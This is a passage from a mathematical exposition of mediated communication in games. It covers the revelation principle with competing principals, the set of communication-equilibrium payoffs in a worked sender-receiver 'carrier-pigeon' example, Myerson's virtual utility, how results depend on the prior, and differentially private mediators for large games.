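An agent who knew that principal 2 had chosen left would lie in state L, to get 5 instead of 3. Suppose instead that principal 2 chooses left with probability α in both states and keeps the choice secret from the agent. The agent is honest in state L only if 3α + 7.5(1 − α) ≥ 5α + 3.5(1 − α), so α is at most 2/3. The agent is honest in state H only if 9α + 5(1 − α) ≥ 7α + 9(1 − α), so α is at least 2/3. The plan therefore works only if α is exactly 2/3 and the informed agent does not know principal 2's choice. But principal 1 has to know that choice, and can learn it only through the agents.

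Principal 2 solves this by splitting the information between the agents. She privately sends each agent a 1 or a 2, and chooses left if the numbers match and right if they differ. She sends (1, 1) and (2, 2) with probability 1/3 each, and (1, 2) and (2, 1) with probability 1/6 each. An agent who sees either number still thinks left has probability 2/3. Principal 1 asks both agents for their numbers, works out the decision and picks the right option, so the principals always get 10.

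Neither agent gains by misreporting the number. The informed agent's expected payoff would fall from 4.5 to at most 3.5 in state L, and from 7.67 to at most 6.33 in state H. The other agent's would fall from 4.5 to 2.5.

Attar and colleagues prove that no equilibrium with standard mechanisms gives the principals a payoff of 10, however many messages the agents can send. The result covers the universal mechanisms that Epstein and Peters introduced in 1999, which let agents describe to each principal what the others are offering. Without the secret numbers, the agents' own messages would have to coordinate the two decisions, and the informed agent could gain by sending the two principals mismatched messages.

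The example is consistent with the revelation principle, because a single mediator in charge of both decisions could ask the informed agent for the state, choose left with probability 2/3 and pick principal 1's option to match. But it shows that a modeller cannot apply the principle to each principal separately when the principals share agents.

Private disclosures can also destroy equilibria. Another of the paper's examples has two principals with opposed interests and three agents, two of whom know the state. With standard mechanisms, there are equilibria in which principal 2 gets any payoff from 5 to 5.5. To hold her to 5, principal 1 has to make a different decision in each state, and he needs the agents' help to do that. Principal 2 can prevent this by choosing at random and telling only one of the informed agents what she chose. In some cases, that agent then wants the same decision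 from principal 1 as she does, and will not help hold her to 5. This guarantees her at least 5 + 1/6. Telling both informed agents would not work, because principal 1 could then check their reports against each other.

Attar and colleagues prove a replacement for the lost principle in settings with at least two principals and two agents. Each principal sends private signals to the agents, and each agent then reports to each principal its type and the signals it received from the other principals. Every equilibrium outcome of the competition among principals, even one that involves many rounds of messages, is also an equilibrium outcome of this one-round game. In that equilibrium, the principals do not randomise over their mechanisms and the agents report truthfully.

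The new result restores a standard form and makes long exchanges unnecessary, but the reports are no longer as simple as a type. The signals are numbers between 0 and 1, so an agent with two types may need infinitely many possible reports. Since the agents in the model take no actions that affect payoffs, the result covers honest reporting but not obedience to a mediator's recommendations.

### Possible outcomes and actual mediation

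Even with a single mediator, the revelation principle concerns only which outcomes are possible, not how real mediators work or should work. If a lawyer reaches an outcome by asking vague questions over several meetings, some direct device could produce the same outcome by collecting types and recommending actions. The players might still prefer the lawyer or a private talk, since the direct device requires them to reveal everything to the mediator. Vida and Forges regard plain conversation as more natural for this reason. Gerardi adds that a machine could replace the mediator, but someone impartial would have to program it, because the players would program it in their own interest.

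The simulation also reproduces only the equilibrium the mediator is copying. The direct game can have other equilibria, as the pigeon game does, and the principle gives no reason to expect players to choose the honest one.

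## The set of payoffs a mediator can achieve

By the revelation principle, it is enough to consider devices that satisfy the inequality for lying and disobeying. Forges characterised the achievable payoffs on this basis in 1986. For games in which the players act once, Vida and Forges write the set as

M = { U(q) : q is a communication equilibrium },

where U(q) lists the interim payoffs that q gives to every type of every player when all are honest and obedient. M is always a convex polyhedron. This is a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, such as a polygon or a cube, that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

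### Why the set has flat sides

Each side of the inequality is a sum of the probabilities q(a | t), multiplied by beliefs and payoffs that the game fixes, so the inequality is linear in q. There are finitely many inequalities, because a player with m types and k actions has m² combinations of true type and report, and k^k replacement rules for each. The carrier-pigeon game has 4 inequalities for the sender and 27 for the receiver, and all but four are trivial or redundant.

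Each linear inequality rules out the devices on one side of a flat surface. Salamanca Lugo (2016), in *The Value of Mediated Communication*, notes that in sender-receiver games the remaining devices form a convex polyhedron that is closed, bounded and non-empty. The same holds with any number of informed players. Every communication equilibrium is therefore a weighted average of the polyhedron's corners. Payoffs are also linear in q, so a weighted average of devices gives the same weighted average of their payoffs. We can therefore find M by computing the payoffs at the corners and taking all their weighted averages.

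Convexity means that a mediator with two workable devices can achieve any weighted average of their payoffs. The mediator tosses a weighted coin, uses the device the coin selects, and keeps the result secret. A player who deviates must then use the same lie and the same replacement rule for both devices. Since this deviation gains nothing against either device, it gains nothing on average.

Nash equilibria do not have this property, because they require the probability of each list of actions to be the product of the players' separate probabilities. In Aumann's two-by-two game, the Nash payoffs are three isolated points.

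### Why the set is never empty

Every finite Bayesian game has at least one Nash equilibrium, possibly in random strategies. A mediator can simulate any Nash equilibrium, so M contains every Nash payoff. Because M is convex, it also contains every average of Nash payoffs.

For games without private information, one can also prove without Nash's theorem that a correlated equilibrium exists. Forges and Ray credit Hart and Schmeidler (1989) and Nau and McCardle (1990) with elementary proofs that use only the theory of linear inequalities.

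M is often larger than the set of averages of Nash payoffs. In Forges's game with types s and t, for example, those averages give each player at most 1/2, while a mediator can give each player 1. In other games the mediator adds nothing. Forges and Ray mention two-person zero-sum games, where a correlated equilibrium cannot make both players better off. They also mention a result by Liu (1996) that when firms choose quantities and face linear demand and constant marginal costs, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, so a mediator could not help the firms collude.

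### A floor under every achievable payoff

A player can always ignore the mediator, and this sets a minimum for what each type must receive. A list of payoffs x_i(t_i) for the types of player i is interim individually rational if the other players have some fixed plan y, which gives the probability y(a_{-i} | t_{-i}) of their actions when their types are t_{-i}, such that for every type t_i

x_i(t_i) ≥ max_b Σ_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i} | t_i) Σ_{a_{-i}} y(a_{-i} | t_{-i}) u_i(t, (b, a_{-i})).

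The right side is the most that type t_i can secure against the plan y. The others do not know which type of player i they face, so they have to use the same plan against every type and cannot choose the harshest one for each. With only one type per player, the condition reduces to the usual requirement that a player get at least the lowest payoff the others can hold them to.

Vida and Forges prove that every communication equilibrium meets this condition. Take any report t_i′ and any action b, and suppose that player i, whatever his or her type, reports t_i′ and then plays b regardless of the recommendation. The inequality that defines a communication equilibrium covers this deviation, so

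U_i(t_i) ≥ Σ_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i} | t_i) Σ_{a_{-i}} [Σ_{a_i} q(a_i, a_{-i} | t_i′, t_{-i})] u_i(t, (b, a_{-i})).

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the mediator recommends a_{-i} to the others after hearing t_i′ from player i. It depends on the fixed report t_i′ and not on player i's true type, so it can serve as the plan y. The inequality holds for every b, so it holds for the best b, which completes the proof.

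Vida and Forges interpret the deviation as non-participation. Against the plan y, player i gets the same payoff as a player who sends a meaningless report and ignores the mediator's answer. They prove the lemma for two players, where y is an ordinary strategy of the other player. The same argument works for more players, except that the mediator may correlate the others' actions, which they might not be able to do on their own.

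The converse fails, as the carrier-pigeon game shows. The sender takes no action, so the receiver can secure only the 2 he gets by acting on the prior and always playing Y. The receiver can hold the sender to −1 in state A and 0 in state B by always playing Z, her worst outcome in both states. Playing X in state A and Z in state B gives the sender 2 and 0 respectively and the receiver 3, so both get at least as much as these guaranteed payoffs. Yet no mediator can achieve this plan, because the sender would lie in state B. Individual rationality excludes plans that a player would refuse to join, but not plans that a player would join and then exploit. A binding agreement about actions would not stop the sender from lying either.

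Koessler and Skreta use the same term, interim individually rational, for a stricter condition. In their model, a player who already knows her type chooses the communication device. If she makes an unexpected choice, the others may draw any conclusion about her type, but they must then play a Nash equilibrium of the game without communication, given that conclusion. In Vida and Forges's condition, the others can threaten any action, even one that would hurt themselves. Every communication equilibrium therefore meets Vida and Forges's condition, but some do not meet Koessler and Skreta's. The two conditions are equivalent in the pigeon game, because a receiver convinced that the state was B would choose Z anyway.

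### The carrier-pigeon game at equal odds

When states A and B are equally likely, we can find by hand all the pairs of sender and receiver payoffs that a mediator can achieve. Let x, y and z be the probabilities that the mediator recommends X, Y and Z after report A, and let x′, y′ and z′ be the corresponding probabilities after report B. Each group of three sums to 1. With the payoffs given earlier, the constraints are as follows.

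| Temptation | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Sender in state A reports B | 2x − z ≥ 2x′ − z′ |
| Sender in state B reports A | x′ + 2y′ ≥ x + 2y |
| Receiver hears "X", plays Y | x ≥ 2x′ |
| Receiver hears "Y", plays X | 2y′ ≥ y |
| Receiver hears "Y", plays Z | 2y ≥ y′ |
| Receiver hears "Z", plays Y | z′ ≥ 2z |

The remaining temptations, to play Z after "X" or X after "Z", need no separate check, since the constraints on Y already exclude them. Two constraints in the table, the first and the fourth, also follow from the other four. Twice the ex ante payoffs, S for the sender and R for the receiver, are

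2S = 2x − z + x′ + 2y′

2R = 3x + 2y + 2y′ + 3z′.

To bound the sender's payoff, add the quantity 2y − y′. The receiver's constraint after "Y" keeps it from being negative, so the sum is at least as large as 2S:

2S ≤ 2x + 2y − z + x′ + y′ ≤ 2 + 1 = 3.

The second step holds because x + y and x′ + y′ are at most 1. The sender can therefore get no more than 3/2, which is her payoff with the pigeon that arrives half of the time.

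For the receiver, add the same quantity and also x′ + 2y′ − x − 2y, which the sender's honesty in state B keeps from being negative:

2R ≤ 2x + 2y + x′ + 3y′ + 3z′ ≤ 2 + 3 = 5.

The receiver can therefore get at most 5/2, and gets exactly that only if every inequality in the argument holds with equality. This requires z = 0, x′ = 0, y′ = 2y and 2y′ = x + 2y, and the only solution has y = 1/3. After the report A, the mediator recommends X with probability 2/3 and Y otherwise. After the report B, the mediator recommends Z with probability 1/3 and Y otherwise. The sender's expected payoff is 4/3 in either state.

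With this device, unlike the pigeon, the receiver sometimes learns that the state is B. When the mediator recommends Z instead of Y in state B, it needs fewer Y recommendations in state A to keep the receiver willing to play Y, so it can recommend X more often in state A. This improvement makes the sender worse off in state B, because she gets 0 from Z instead of 2 from Y.

Every efficient compromise between the two lies on a straight line. Let the mediator recommend Y with probability y in state A and 2y in state B, and otherwise recommend X in state A and Z in state B. The payoffs are S = 1 + y and R = 3 − 3y/2. At y = 1/2 this is the pigeon, with payoffs (3/2, 9/4), and at y = 1/3 it is the receiver's best device, with payoffs (4/3, 5/2). Since 2y is a probability, y cannot exceed 1/2. If y were below 1/3, the sender would lie in state B, because she would get 1 + y by lying and only 4y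 by being honest. Along the line, 3S + 2R = 9, so the receiver gains 1.5 for every 1 that the sender gives up.

That line is one side of the set of achievable ex ante payoffs, which is a pentagon. Its corners are:

| Device | After A | After B | Sender in A | Sender in B | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Y | Y | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Best for sender, tilted to A | X 2/3, Y 1/3 | X 1/3, Y 2/3 | 4/3 | 5/3 | 3/2 | 2 |
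| Pigeon | X 1/2, Y 1/2 | Y | 1 | 2 | 3/2 | 9/4 |
| Best for receiver | X 2/3, Y 1/3 | Y 2/3, Z 1/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 5/2 |
| Worst for sender | X 1/2, Y 1/4, Z 1/4 | Y 1/2, Z 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 7/8 | 9/4 |

The same method proves the inequality for each of the five sides. It adds or subtracts multiples of quantities that the constraints make nonnegative until the remaining coefficients are easy to bound.

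| Side | Start from | Then |
|---|---|---|
| S ≤ 3/2 | 2S | add 2y − y′ |
| 3S + 2R ≤ 9 | 6S + 4R | add 4(2y − y′) |
| 22R − 12S ≤ 39 | 22R − 12S | add 15(x′ + 2y′ − x − 2y) and 7(2y − y′) |
| 2S + R ≥ 4 | 4S + 2R | subtract 5(x′ + 2y′ − x − 2y) and 7(z′ − 2z) |
| R ≥ 2 | 2R | subtract x − 2x′ and z′ − 2z |

In the fourth row, for example, the result is 12(x + y + z) − 3x′ − 4y′ − 4z′, which is at least 12 − 4 = 8, so 2S + R is at least 4.

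Without communication, the only Nash equilibrium has the receiver playing Y, so averages of Nash payoffs give only the point (1, 2). The mediator makes the rest of the pentagon achievable. At the last corner, the sender expects 7/8, less than the 1 she would get without communication. She still cannot gain by lying, and if she tried to stay out, the receiver could treat her silence as a report. The lower bound in the individual-rationality lemma is therefore below her payoff in the game without communication.

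### Prices on temptation

The weight on each constraint in these proofs is the rate at which the maximum payoff rises as that constraint is relaxed slightly. In the bound on the sender's payoff, the constraint that keeps the receiver from playing Z after "Y" has weight 1. Suppose that the receiver would obey even if doing so lowered his ex ante payoff by up to 0.01. The mediator could then recommend X in state A with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, and the sender's ex ante payoff would rise by exactly 0.01. The honesty constraints have weight 0 at the sender's maximum, so she could do no better even if the mediator observed the state directly.

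The need to keep the sender honest in state B also limits the receiver's maximum payoff. If the sender told the truth in state B even when lying would give her 0.02 more, the receiver's ex ante payoff could rise by 0.01. The gain is half of 0.02 because state B occurs half of the time.

Myerson turned such prices into a general test of efficiency. He calls a communication equilibrium incentive-efficient if no other communication equilibrium makes some type of some player better off without making another type worse off. Because M has flat sides, every incentive-efficient equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of the types' payoffs with all weights positive. (If M had curved edges, some efficient points might need a weight of zero.) The maximisation has to respect the incentive constraints, which Myerson moves into the payoffs.

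When nobody has private information, let w_i be the weight on player i, and β_i(b | a_i) the price of keeping player i from playing b when told to play a_i. Player i's virtual utility is

v_i(a) = w_i u_i(a) + Σ_b β_i(b | a_i) [u_i(a) − u_i(b, a_{-i})].

Virtual utility exaggerates the difference between a player's payoffs from obeying the mediator and from giving in to a temptation whenever that temptation has a positive multiplier. Myerson proves that a correlated equilibrium is incentive-efficient exactly when there are positive weights on the players' utilities and non-negative multipliers on the incentive constraints that meet two conditions. Only constraints that hold with equality have positive multipliers, and the mediator uses only lists of actions that maximise the sum of the players' virtual utilities.

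His example is Aumann's two-by-two game, with weights of 1 and a price of 2/3 on player 1's temptation to play x1 after "y1" and on player 2's temptation to play y2 after "x2". In the cell (y1, x2), each player really gets 4 but would get 5 from giving in, so each one's virtual utility is 4 − 2/3, or 3.33. In (x1, x2), player 2 gets 1 but would get 0 from giving in, so the virtual utility is 1.67. The totals change as follows:

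| Cell | Sum of payoffs | Sum of virtual utilities |
|---|---|---|
| (x1, x2) | 6 | 6.67 |
| (y1, x2) | 8 | 6.67 |
| (y1, y2) | 6 | 6.67 |
| (x1, y2) | 0 | 0 |

If the mediator maximised payoffs alone, it would always recommend (y1, x2), and the players would disobey. When it maximises virtual utilities instead, the three useful cells tie, so it is willing to randomise among them. This confirms that 3.33 each is the best equal payoff.

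Private information adds a second kind of temptation, since one type may want to pass for another. Let w_i(t_i) be the weight on type t_i, and α_i(r, δ | t_i) the price of keeping that type from reporting r and then replacing recommendations by the rule δ. Collecting everything that multiplies q(a | t) gives, up to a choice of scale, the virtual utility

v_i(t, a) = [w_i(t_i) + Σ_{r, δ} α_i(r, δ | t_i)] p(t_{-i} | t_i) u_i(t, a) − Σ_{s, δ} α_i(t_i, δ | s) p(t_{-i} | s) u_i((s, t_{-i}), (δ(a_i), a_{-i})).

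The first term gives more weight to the payoff of type t_i if preventing that type from lying or disobeying limits what the mediator can achieve. The second subtracts what each other type s would get by claiming to be t_i, and also what t_i would get by reporting honestly and disobeying. For each list of types, an efficient device recommends only actions that maximise the sum of these virtual utilities.

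In the pigeon game, if the mediator gives the sender's and the receiver's ex ante payoffs equal weight, the multiplier on the constraint that keeps the sender from reporting A in state B is 1/3. The multiplier on the constraint that keeps the receiver from playing Z after the message "Y" is 5/3. The figures below are for one state, before multiplying by its probability.

| State and action | Sum of payoffs | Sender's temptation | Receiver's temptation | Virtual total |
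|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, X | 5 | −1/3 | 0 | 14/3 |
| A, Y | 2 | −2/3 | +10/3 | 14/3 |
| A, Z | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B, X | 1 | +1/3 | 0 | 4/3 |
| B, Y | 4 | +2/3 | −5/3 | 3 |
| B, Z | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The entries come directly from the payoffs. For example, playing Y in state A would give a sender who lies in state B a payoff of 2, which the multiplier of 1/3 turns into a deduction of 2/3. Playing Y in state A also helps keep the receiver obedient, because a receiver who switched to Z would lose 2, and this adds 2 · 5/3.

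The sum of payoffs is highest with X in state A and Y in state B, but that plan failed earlier because recommending Y revealed the state. The virtual totals are equal for X and Y in state A, and for Y and Z in state B. The mediator should therefore randomise between the tied actions in each state, with probabilities determined by the two binding constraints. The result is the receiver's best device, whose payoffs add up to 4/3 + 5/2 = 23/6, slightly more than the pigeon's 15/4.

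If the sender's weight is w times the receiver's and w is at most 3/2, the loss from requiring honesty is 1 − 2w/3. At w = 3/2 the loss is zero, and every device on the line between the receiver's best device and the pigeon is equally good. For larger w, the pigeon is best.

Myerson gives an example in which one type of seller's temptation to lie greatly reduces another type's sales. The seller knows whether his goods are good or bad. Good ones are worth $40 a unit to him and $50 to the buyer, and bad ones are worth $20 to him. In one incentive-efficient plan, a seller with bad goods sells everything at $30 a unit, and a seller with good goods sells only a third of his supply, at $50 a unit. A seller with bad goods earns $10 per unit of supply if he is honest. He earns the same if he claims they are good, because he then makes $30 a unit on a third of his supply. If the plan let a seller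 with good goods sell more at $50, a seller with bad goods would lie. In Myerson's terms, the bad type jeopardises the good type, which raises the good type's virtual value for his own goods from $40 to $50. Selling them then brings no virtual gain, even though each unsold unit wastes a real gain of $10. Honesty is the only constraint in this example because the terms of trade are binding.

Incentive efficiency treats the types of a player separately, so more devices are efficient than one would expect from the line in the pigeon game. The pigeon and the device in the second row of the table of corners both give the sender 3/2 ex ante, but the pigeon gives the receiver 9/4 instead of 2. If the players chose a device before the sender learned the state, the receiver would prefer the pigeon and the sender would be indifferent. Once the sender knows that the state is A, she prefers the other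 device, which gives her 4/3 instead of 1.

That other device is incentive-efficient. To improve on it, a mediator would have to give the sender at least 4/3 in state A and 5/3 in state B. These payoffs sum to 3, the most she can get in total, so she must get exactly 4/3 in state A. Among the devices that reach this maximum, her payoff in state A is 1 + x′ and the receiver's payoff is 9/4 − 3x′/4. The receiver therefore gets 2, the same as under that device.

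A mediator who cared only about the sender's payoff in state A could raise it further, to as high as 8/5. After the report A, the mediator would recommend X with probability 4/5 and Y with probability 1/5. After the report B, the mediator would recommend X and Y with probability 2/5 each, and Z with probability 1/5. The sender would then get only 6/5 in state B, and the receiver would get 21/10.

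## How the mediator depends on the prior

The pentagon describes the achievable payoffs in the carrier-pigeon game only when states A and B are equally likely. If the odds change, the receiver draws a different conclusion from the same recommendation, and a rule that worked before may fail. A mediator therefore usually has to know something about the players' beliefs before choosing a rule.

### Where the prior enters the constraints

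The inequality that rules out profitable lying and disobeying depends on the prior p through the beliefs p(t_{-i} | t_i). The prior also gives the weights p(t_i) used to average interim payoffs into ex ante payoffs. These weights affect how a designer ranks devices, but not which devices are communication equilibria.

The sender in the pigeon game knows the state, so her constraints do not include the probabilities of the states. Only the receiver's constraints depend on the prior.

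Multiplying both sides of the general inequality by p(t_i) gives

Σ_{t_{-i}} Σ_a q(a | t) p(t) u_i(t, a) ≥ Σ_{t_{-i}} Σ_a q(a | t_i′, t_{-i}) p(t) u_i(t, (δ_i(a_i), a_{-i})).

The constraints now contain probabilities and payoffs only as products, p(t) times a payoff at the true types t. Suppose that another prior p′ gives positive probability to the same lists of types. Replacing p by p′ then changes the constraints in the same way as keeping p and multiplying all payoffs at t by p′(t)/p(t). The game with prior p′ and the original payoffs therefore has the same communication equilibria as the game with prior p and the rescaled payoffs.

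Raising the probability of state A from 1/2 to 2/3 doubles the odds of A against B. The receiver's constraints are the same as if the states were still equally likely but his payoffs in state A were doubled. Someone who saw only which recommendations the receiver follows could not tell the two cases apart.

For a fixed device, the inequality is also linear in p, so a device that is a communication equilibrium under two priors is also one under every weighted average of them. In a game with two states, the priors under which a given device is a communication equilibrium form a single interval.

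The receiver's minimum payoff under Vida and Forges's interim individual rationality condition also depends on the prior. If π is the probability of state A, the receiver can secure the largest of 3π, 2 and 3(1 − π) by ignoring the mediator. This is 2 at π = 0.5 and 2.4 at π = 0.8. The sender's minimum payoffs do not depend on the prior.

### The pigeon at other odds

The half-reliable pigeon gives "X" or "Y" with equal probability in state A, and always "Y" in state B. A receiver who hears "Y" thinks that the state is A with probability

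(π/2) / (π/2 + 1 − π) = π / (2 − π).

He is willing to play Y if this lies between 1/3 and 2/3, which means that π is between 1/2 and 4/5. For lower π he would play Z after "Y", and for higher π he would play X. Since the other constraints do not depend on π, the half-reliable pigeon is an equilibrium exactly when 1/2 ≤ π ≤ 4/5.

This device works at π = 1/2, but only just. If the receiver thought A had probability 0.49, he would play Z after hearing "Y". The sender in state B would then get 0 from reporting truthfully and 1/2 from reporting A, so she would lie.

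Now let the pigeon arrive with probability r. When none arrives, the probability of A is π(1 − r)/(1 − πr). This is at least 1/3 when

r ≤ (3π − 1)/(2π),

and at most 2/3 when r ≥ (3π − 2)/π. The sender is honest for every r, because in state B the truth gives her 2 and a lie gives her 2 − r. Her ex ante payoff is 2πr + 2(1 − π), which rises with r, so she wants the most reliable pigeon that the receiver's constraint allows. At r = (3π − 1)/(2π), her payoff is (3π − 1) + 2(1 − π) = 1 + π.

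No other device does better for her. Let x, y and z again be the probabilities of recommending X, Y and Z after report A, and x′, y′ and z′ the probabilities after report B. Her ex ante payoff is

S = π(2x − z) + (1 − π)(x′ + 2y′).

The receiver plays Y rather than Z after "Y" only if 2πy ≥ (1 − π)y′. Adding the nonnegative quantity 2πy − (1 − π)y′ to S gives

S ≤ π(2x + 2y − z) + (1 − π)(x′ + y′) ≤ 2π + (1 − π) = 1 + π.

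The sender's best payoff is therefore 1 + π when π is at least 1/3, since only then is the required reliability between 0 and 1. The table compares the results of using the best pigeon and of not communicating at several priors.

| π | Reliabilities that work | Best for sender | Sender, without → with | Receiver, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 to 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.2 → 1.4 | 2 → 2.1 |
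| 0.5 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 → 1.5 | 2 → 2.25 |
| 2/3 | 0 to 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.67 or 1.67 → 1.67 | 2 → 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1/2 to 7/8 | 7/8 | 1.8 → 1.8 | 2.4 → 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 7/9 to 17/18 | 17/18 | 1.9 → 1.9 | 2.7 → 2.85 |

Without communication, the receiver is indifferent between X and Y at π = 2/3, so the sender's payoff depends on which he picks. At higher values of π he plays X, which gives the sender 1 + π. The pigeon then adds nothing to her ex ante payoff, though it raises the receiver's from 3π to 3(1 + π)/2.

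When π is below 1/3, the mediator doesn't help. The receiver obeys "X" only if x′ is less than x/4 (or both are zero), and obeys "Y" only if y′ is less than y (or both are zero). But the sender is honest in state B only if x′ + 2y′ ≥ x + 2y. These conditions can all hold only if x, y, x′ and y′ are zero, so the mediator must always recommend Z. The sender gets −1 in state A and 0 in state B, or −π on average.

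Her best payoff therefore jumps from about −1/3 to 4/3 as π reaches 1/3. Salamanca Lugo shows that such jumps can occur in sender-receiver games with a mediator. If the sender could commit to a way of revealing the state, her best payoff would be a concave function of the prior, so it would not jump at any prior strictly between 0 and 1. In the pigeon game it would be 4π for π below 1/3, because she would not need an incentive to report the state truthfully.

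Small changes in beliefs can have large effects in other games as well. In 1998, Kajii and Morris found the conditions under which two priors lead to similar strategic behaviour. Rothschild (2005), in *Payoff continuity in incomplete information games*, corrects one of their proofs and argues that, because the conditions are restrictive, economists should choose priors for their models carefully.

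A mediator who is unsure of the odds can trade some of the players' payoff for safety. A pigeon of reliability r works for every π from 1/(3 − 2r) to 2/(3 − r). At r = 1/4, this range runs from 0.4 to about 0.73, and the sender gets 1.25 instead of 1.5 if the odds turn out to be equal. A pigeon that is slightly less reliable than it could be lowers each player's payoff a little, but one that is slightly too reliable destroys the equilibrium.

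### Devices that work for every prior

A device that worked for every prior would free the mediator from this problem. The ex post requirement is that, for every list of types t, every player i, every report t_i′ and every replacement rule δ_i,

Σ_a q(a | t) u_i(t, a) ≥ Σ_a q(a | t_i′, t_{-i}) u_i(t, (δ_i(a_i), a_{-i})).

This condition does not involve beliefs about types. Honesty and obedience must be best for player i even if player i knows everyone's type, though the player may still be uncertain about the mediator's random draw.

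If the ex post condition holds, multiplying it by p(t) and summing over t_{-i} gives the ordinary constraint for any prior p. Conversely, a prior can put nearly all its probability on one list t, which brings the ordinary constraint arbitrarily close to the ex post condition at t. A device therefore satisfies the ex post condition exactly when it is a communication equilibrium for every prior.

In Forges's small game with types s and t, the mediator can use the same device however likely each type is, because that device gives both players their highest possible payoff for either type.

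The pigeon game has no device that works for every prior. A receiver who knew the state was A would follow only the recommendation X, and one who knew it was B would follow only Z. Such a device would therefore have to reveal the state fully, and the sender would then lie in state B.

Allowing small gains from deviating doesn't help much. Suppose that nobody can gain more than η by deviating in either state. In state A, the receiver could gain y + 3z by always playing X, so z is at most η/3. In state B, he could gain y′ + 3x′ by always playing Z, so the sender's honest payoff, x′ + 2y′, is at most 2η. If she lies in state B, she gets x + 2y = 1 + y − z, which is at least 1 − η/3. Her gain from lying is therefore at least 1 − 7η/3. Since this gain can't exceed η, η must be at least 0.3. For comparison, the receiver's payoffs in this game range from 0 to 3.

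### Mediators for large games without a prior

In games with many players, a mediator can come close to meeting the ex post requirement. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) studies mediators that collect reports and make suggestions without using any prior. One example is a smartphone app that suggests routes to drivers, who can refuse to use it, ignore its advice or mislead it to get a better route.

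The results need two assumptions:

- The game is large. If one player changes action, no other player's payoff changes by more than a small amount λ, typically about 1/n with n players. A player's own action can still matter a great deal to that player.
- Values are private. A player's payoff depends on everyone's actions but only on that player's own type.

The pigeon game violates both, since the receiver's choice strongly affects the sender and the sender's type determines what the receiver wants.

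Kearns and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mediator. A weak mediator has the powers of the mediator in a communication equilibrium, but players may opt out. A strong mediator can verify the type of anyone who opts in, so players can opt out or disobey its recommendations but cannot lie about their types.

Even in a large game, it may not work for the mediator to treat the reports as true, compute an equilibrium of the resulting game and tell each player their part in it, because one report may change which equilibrium the mediator picks.

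Suppose many people choose between a beach and a mountain. Each gets a payoff equal to the fraction of the others who choose the same place, plus 0.5 for being at the place they prefer. Everyone going to the beach is an equilibrium, and so is everyone going to the mountain. Now let the mediator send everyone to the beach if an odd number of people report preferring it, and to the mountain otherwise. If the honest count is even, a beach lover can claim to prefer the mountain, which makes the count odd and sends everyone to the beach. The liar gains 0.5, however many people there are. A single report can therefore change everyone's payoff, even though one person's choice of place has little effect on anyone else's.

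The remedy is to limit how much any one report can affect the advice to other people. Kearns and colleagues use a version of differential privacy, a concept that computer scientists developed in order to publish statistics without exposing individuals. Let M(τ) be the random list of recommendations after the reports τ. The mediator satisfies joint differential privacy with parameters ε and δ if, for every player i, any two reports τ_i and τ_i′, any reports τ_{-i} by the others and any set B of recommendations to the others,

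P[M(τ_i, τ_{-i})_{-i} ∈ B] ≤ e^ε P[M(τ_i′, τ_{-i})_{-i} ∈ B] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, a change in player i's report barely changes the distribution of the other players' advice. Player i's own advice can change completely, as it must to suit player i's type, whereas ordinary differential privacy would restrict that change too.

Suppose that such a mediator, with probability at least 1 − β, recommends actions that form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game with the reported types, in which nobody can gain more than η by switching. If payoffs lie between 0 and U, no player can gain more than

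η′ = η + U(ε + δ + β)

by lying or disobeying, whatever the types are. An honest, obedient player is already within η of the best reply to what the others do. Lying changes the others' behaviour only slightly, which is worth at most U(ε + δ). The last term, Uβ, allows for the chance that the mediator fails to find an equilibrium.

The mediator must still find an equilibrium while giving each report so little influence. Kearns and colleagues do this with a weak mediator for congestion games, in which people choose among facilities such as roads and the cost of each facility depends on how many people use it. In a traffic game, a driver's type is their starting point and destination.

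The mediator simulates the drivers one at a time. Each simulated driver switches routes if the saving is large enough, and the mediator keeps a count of the cars on each road, with some random noise added. When the game is large, a driver who has just switched has no reason to switch again until many others have moved. Each driver therefore affects the counts only a few times, and a little noise is enough to hide any one driver's influence. The mediator's final advice to a driver depends only on the noisy counts and that driver's own type.

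If λ is about 1/n, the error η′ shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of roads, so sixteen times as many players would halve it. For strong mediators, Kearns and colleagues prove a similar result for every large game with private values. Simulated players learn from noisy payoffs over many rounds, and their average behaviour approaches a correlated equilibrium of the game with the true types. The error again shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4) and grows with the square root of the number of actions.

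The general result needs a mediator that can check types because a correlated equilibrium can give a player a recommendation that reveals something about what others will do, and a player could lie about her type to get it. In an example from Kearns and colleagues, player 1 is indifferent between all outcomes, and the mediator sends him to the beach or the mountain at random. Player 2 gets 1/2 for being at the beach, plus 1 for being where player 1 is if she is social, or where he is not if she is antisocial. The mediator sends a social player 2 to the beach and an antisocial one wherever player 1 is not, so a social player 2 could find player 1 by claiming to be antisocial.

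A social player 2 expects 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 if she is honest and obedient. If she claims to be antisocial and does the opposite of what the mediator recommends, she always meets player 1 and expects 1 + 1/4 = 5/4. She gains even though the privacy condition holds perfectly, since her report has no effect on the advice to player 1. The same combination of lying and disobeying defeated the coin device earlier. A mediator can prevent the lie if it can verify types, or remove the benefit of lying by recommending an approximate Nash equilibrium, since each player's advice is then already close to the best reply to what the others actually do. Kearns and colleagues left open whether weak mediators exist for all large games.

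One drawback of mediators that need no prior is that their equilibria are only approximate. Kearns and colleagues give a game in which honesty can't be exactly optimal. Player 1 gets 1 for going to his favourite place, less a small amount ε if player 2 is there too. Player 2 gets ε for being where player 1 is. In the only equilibrium of the game with known types, player 1 goes to his favourite place and player 2 follows. Player 1 can therefore gain ε by lying to the mediator about his favourite place, which sends player 2 elsewhere. Kearns and colleagues also prove that no method based on joint differential privacy can bring the error below roughly 1/√n in all large games, where n is the number of players, so a much more exact mediator would need a different technique.

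The designer also cannot control which equilibrium results. The theorem guarantees some approximate equilibrium of the game with the true types, but it may be a poor one. In some classes of game this does little harm, because every equilibrium achieves a good share of the highest possible total payoff.

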